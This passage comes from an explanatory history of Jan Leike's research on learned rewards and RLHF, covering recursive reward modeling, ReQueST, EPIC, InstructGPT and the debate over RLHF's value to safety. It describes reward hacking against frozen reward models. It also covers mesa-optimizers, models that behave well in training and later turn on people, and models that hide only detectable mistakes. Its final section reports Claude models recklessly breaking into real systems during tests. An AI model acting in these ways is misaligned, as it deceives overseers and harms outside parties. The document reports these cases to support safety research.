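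On the reward-result gap, Leike replied that many researchers were already working on making RL agents better at maximising their rewards. This addresses the worry about agents that fail through lack of skill, but not the worry about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search for ways to reach a goal of their own that may differ from the training goal. He called mesa-optimizers an open question and wanted to see a demonstration of how one could arise.

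The interviewer compared recursive reward modeling with work at OpenAI and at Ought, another research organisation. Leike agreed that they had a lot in common, since all were trying to build a training signal for tasks too hard for people to judge. But he said OpenAI and Ought mostly discussed question-answering systems and fine-tuning language models to reason through hard problems by breaking them into easier ones. DeepMind wanted to train agents that take a series of actions in the world, because Leike believed people would build such agents anyway. OpenAI later adopted his idea for its own models, and its *Our approach to alignment research* lists recursive reward modeling among the techniques OpenAI wanted to use.

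### Other papers on learned rewards

Leike's other DeepMind papers addressed particular parts of the programme. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), he and his co-authors trained agents in simple grid worlds to arrange objects according to instructions. The reward model learned from examples of finished arrangements rather than from comparisons.

In the 2017 system, an agent had to do something bad before a person could mark it as bad. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem of unacceptable outcomes with a method called ReQueST. It first learned how the environment responds to actions, then invented behaviour for the user to label as good, neutral or unsafe. Some examples had the highest predicted reward, so that the user could catch errors like the one in Hero before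 any agent acted on them. Others had the lowest predicted reward, were unlike anything seen before, or made several reward models disagree.

In one test, an agent had to cross a map to a goal and avoid a trap. With ReQueST it never entered the trap, while agents trained with two comparison methods entered it in 75 percent of attempts. The researchers had designed the training so that the comparison methods would rarely encounter the trap, so the result is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere. All the labels came from simulated users. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, acknowledged that the method needs a good model of the environment, which can be hard to get for realistic scenes.

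Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, looked for a way to check a learned reward without training an agent on it, because a trained agent's behavior can hide mistakes in the reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent will still go to A, so the mistake shows only if A becomes unavailable and the agent picks C, the worst option.

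Their measure, EPIC, compares two reward functions directly. It first removes differences that can't change which behaviour is best, then calculates the correlation ρ between the rewards over a wide range of situations. The distance between the two functions is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. If a learned reward is close to the true one, an agent that maximises the learned reward perfectly will also do nearly as well as possible on the true one, provided that the comparison covers the situations the agent meets. Researchers can use EPIC to tell a bad reward from a badly trained agent, but they need the true reward, or a good substitute, to compare with.

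A later version of that paper comes closest to being a third joint publication, because it lists Leike at OpenAI and Legg at DeepMind. But according to a note, Leike did part of the work while still at DeepMind, so the two affiliations probably reflect his change of job. The collaboration appears to have produced only the 2017 and 2018 papers. Leike's homepage lists no others, but its selected publications also omit the 2018 Atari paper, so others could be missing too.

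## When did Leike join OpenAI, and what became of the work?

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, after the lab had announced Amodei's departure, so he was never on Amodei's team there. He had worked with that team only while he was at DeepMind.

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which became the AI company Anthropic. Leike's arrival is harder to date, because neither of two interviews from 2023 gives the month. In AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan said Leike had spent four years at DeepMind before joining OpenAI "in early 2021", and Leike didn't correct this. Wiblin, who interviewed him again that year for 80,000 Hours, said he had been head of alignment at OpenAI since 2021.

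Leike joined OpenAI as many of the people who had worked on alignment were leaving, so he had little chance to work there with his co-authors from 2017. Christiano left at the end of January 2021, so he and Leike can have overlapped by a few weeks at most. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and that appointed him to its board in September 2026. The evidence that Brown left is only second-hand. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a commenter passed on a report by the writer Gwern that Brown had left too, but gave no date. Other commenters named Olah and Clark among the departures, and one added that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team.

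### From clips to text

By then OpenAI had moved the method from games to language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the first two papers on this, but Leike did not.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started with GPT-2, which could already write passable English. Contractors read the beginning of a text and picked the best of four possible continuations. The formula for turning choices into rewards was the one from 2017, extended to four options. The reward model gave each text a single score, whereas in 2017 it had scored every step and added up the results. The new reward model also began as a copy of the language model, so it didn't have to learn English from the contractors' choices.

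Starting with a competent model created a new problem. An agent that begins by flailing at random has nothing to lose, but a language model that chases a high score can forget how to write. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a model trained only to sound cheerful would end up producing incoherent text. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R = r − β ln(π / ρ)

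Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.1 for summaries of news articles. If training has made a summary 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. The team scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's texts, so the summary must score almost half a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty. The penalty also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that people have judged, where the reward model is more reliable.

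With 5,000 comparisons, the method trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the results to those of the original model 86 percent of the time.

Summaries went less well. The model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Yet after 60,000 comparisons, contractors preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some contractors checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Contractors liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries.

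This resembles the simulated gripper's trick but is milder, because copying does keep a summary true. In a check of 30 news summaries from the copying model, 29 were accurate, compared with 20 out of 30 from a version that paraphrased more.

### Why feedback stopped being online

The 2017 and 2018 experiments strongly supported online feedback, but the evidence from text was mixed. For the two writing styles, it made no difference whether people judged only the original model's output or kept judging as the model changed. For summaries of Reddit posts, contractors preferred the model trained with online feedback 71 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 64 percent in its results table. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that random variation between training runs might explain much of the difference in automatic scores.

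They still advised against collecting judgements, fitting the reward model and training the language model all at once, because a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The quality of the contractors' answers was also hard to control, because by the time the team identified a careless contractor, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. They recommended working in batches instead: collecting judgements, training the reward model, freezing it while the language model trains, then collecting judgements of the new model's output.

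Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using larger models built like GPT-3. As in the 2018 Atari work, training began with imitation, this time of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers then gathered about 65,000 comparisons in large batches. They trained the contractors closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

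A model trained on human feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times that size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43 percent. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

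The method had also come to require much more human labor and computing. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours from contractors, compared with about five for an Atari agent in 2017. The RL stage for their larger model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days.

The reward model was now frozen within each run, as in the 2018 test that had led to reward hacking in Atari. The penalty had to prevent the same failure, and it worked only while it was strong enough. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties and had people judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality rose at first, then fell while the predicted reward stayed high, until the summaries that the reward model rated highest were the ones people liked least.

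They found that the reward model favored longer summaries more than people did, a bias that another model could exploit. Contractors made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked whether the reward model preferred the improved version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the people judging the edits.

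### Leike's part in InstructGPT

Leike did work on the next step, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and lists Christiano and Leike next to each other near the end of its 20 authors. Its aim comes from Leike's 2018 agenda.

InstructGPT had to handle whatever people typed, rather than a single task like summarising. The team used prompts that users had submitted to earlier models through OpenAI's commercial service. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, then collected people's comparisons of the models' answers, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train GPT-3 further with RL. Here too, people's judgements formed a training dataset, whereas the contractors in 2017 had watched the model as it learned.

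*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports that people generally preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and that the small model was also better at following explicit constraints in an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues found the latter for InstructGPT models in general. *Jan Leike*, a biography on the website of the research training programme MATS, credits him with involvement in ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4 as well.

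### Did this help safety?

By the time ChatGPT became popular, the method was generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and safety researchers disagreed about whether developing it had been a good idea. Christiano defended his work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. He argued that more ambitious remedies also learn from expensive human judgements, so someone had to show that the basic version was practical before anyone could build them. He didn't claim that RLHF solves alignment. He wrote that simple versions might prove unworkable, because it is hard to evaluate the consequences of an action and because a system could behave well in training and later turn on people too quickly for them to correct it.

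One objection to RLHF is that it sped up AI products. Christiano thought the commercial effect was small, since imitation worked nearly as well and companies could fix obvious problems in other ways. A commenter under the essay found this view baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and the commenter guessed that this had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. The commenter gave RLHF most of the credit.

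The summarisation results count against Christiano here, because a small model trained on feedback clearly beat a much larger one trained by imitation. The comparison wasn't quite fair, though. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so better imitation data might have closed some of the gap. InstructGPT was also a commercial product from the start, built on customers' prompts, which makes it hard to argue that the method's value lay only in research.

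How much blame or credit the safety researchers deserve also depends on what would have happened without them. A commenter in the same discussion argued that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, specialised in RL and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. That seems likely in the long run, but it doesn't tell us how many months or years the earlier papers saved. The $10 billion figure doesn't either, because it is a guess about ChatGPT's total effect.

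Leike agreed with a different objection, that RLHF leaves the hard cases unsolved. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues "fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale", because it assumes that people can tell which of two answers is better. That assumption was mostly true of ChatGPT's work in 2023, but would stop being true as systems took on tasks that people understand less well. He also pointed out that RLHF trains a system to avoid mistakes that people would find. The system might generalise to avoiding all mistakes or only those that people can detect, and its behaviour would look the same to the people checking it in both cases.

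Some participants in these debates suggested that safety researchers should leave RLHF to companies, which needed it for their products anyway, and work on the problems it can't fix. Leike's plan shows why that work is hard to separate from RLHF. He still wanted AI helpers to assist human judges, as in recursive reward modeling, for instance by pointing out possible bugs in a long program. People can judge such a helper's work directly, so ordinary RLHF could train it. If this works, Christiano was right that the basic method had to come first. But if people can't tell when a helper has left something out, RLHF has mainly produced better products and postponed the problems it can't fix.

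### Reward hacking and assisted evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept working on such helpers. Leike co-wrote *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* in 2024, and in early 2025 he listed AI-assisted oversight among his team's projects at Anthropic. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. Models still pursue goals in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Alignment* page includes an October 2026 report on unintended actions by its model Claude during evaluations and internal use, and an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. In September 2026, Hubinger said that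 Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

### Leike after 2022

In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of Superalignment, a project that aimed to solve that problem within four years using 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. On 28 May, according to Mobile World Live, he announced that he had joined Anthropic, where he and Amodei, who had first published together in 2017, worked for the same company for the first time.

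His current role at Anthropic is uncertain. In December 2025 his MATS biography listed him as co-lead of the Alignment Science team, but in September 2026 both Stanciuc and Fortune (2026) named Hubinger as its lead. These accounts could all be correct if the team has more than one lead.
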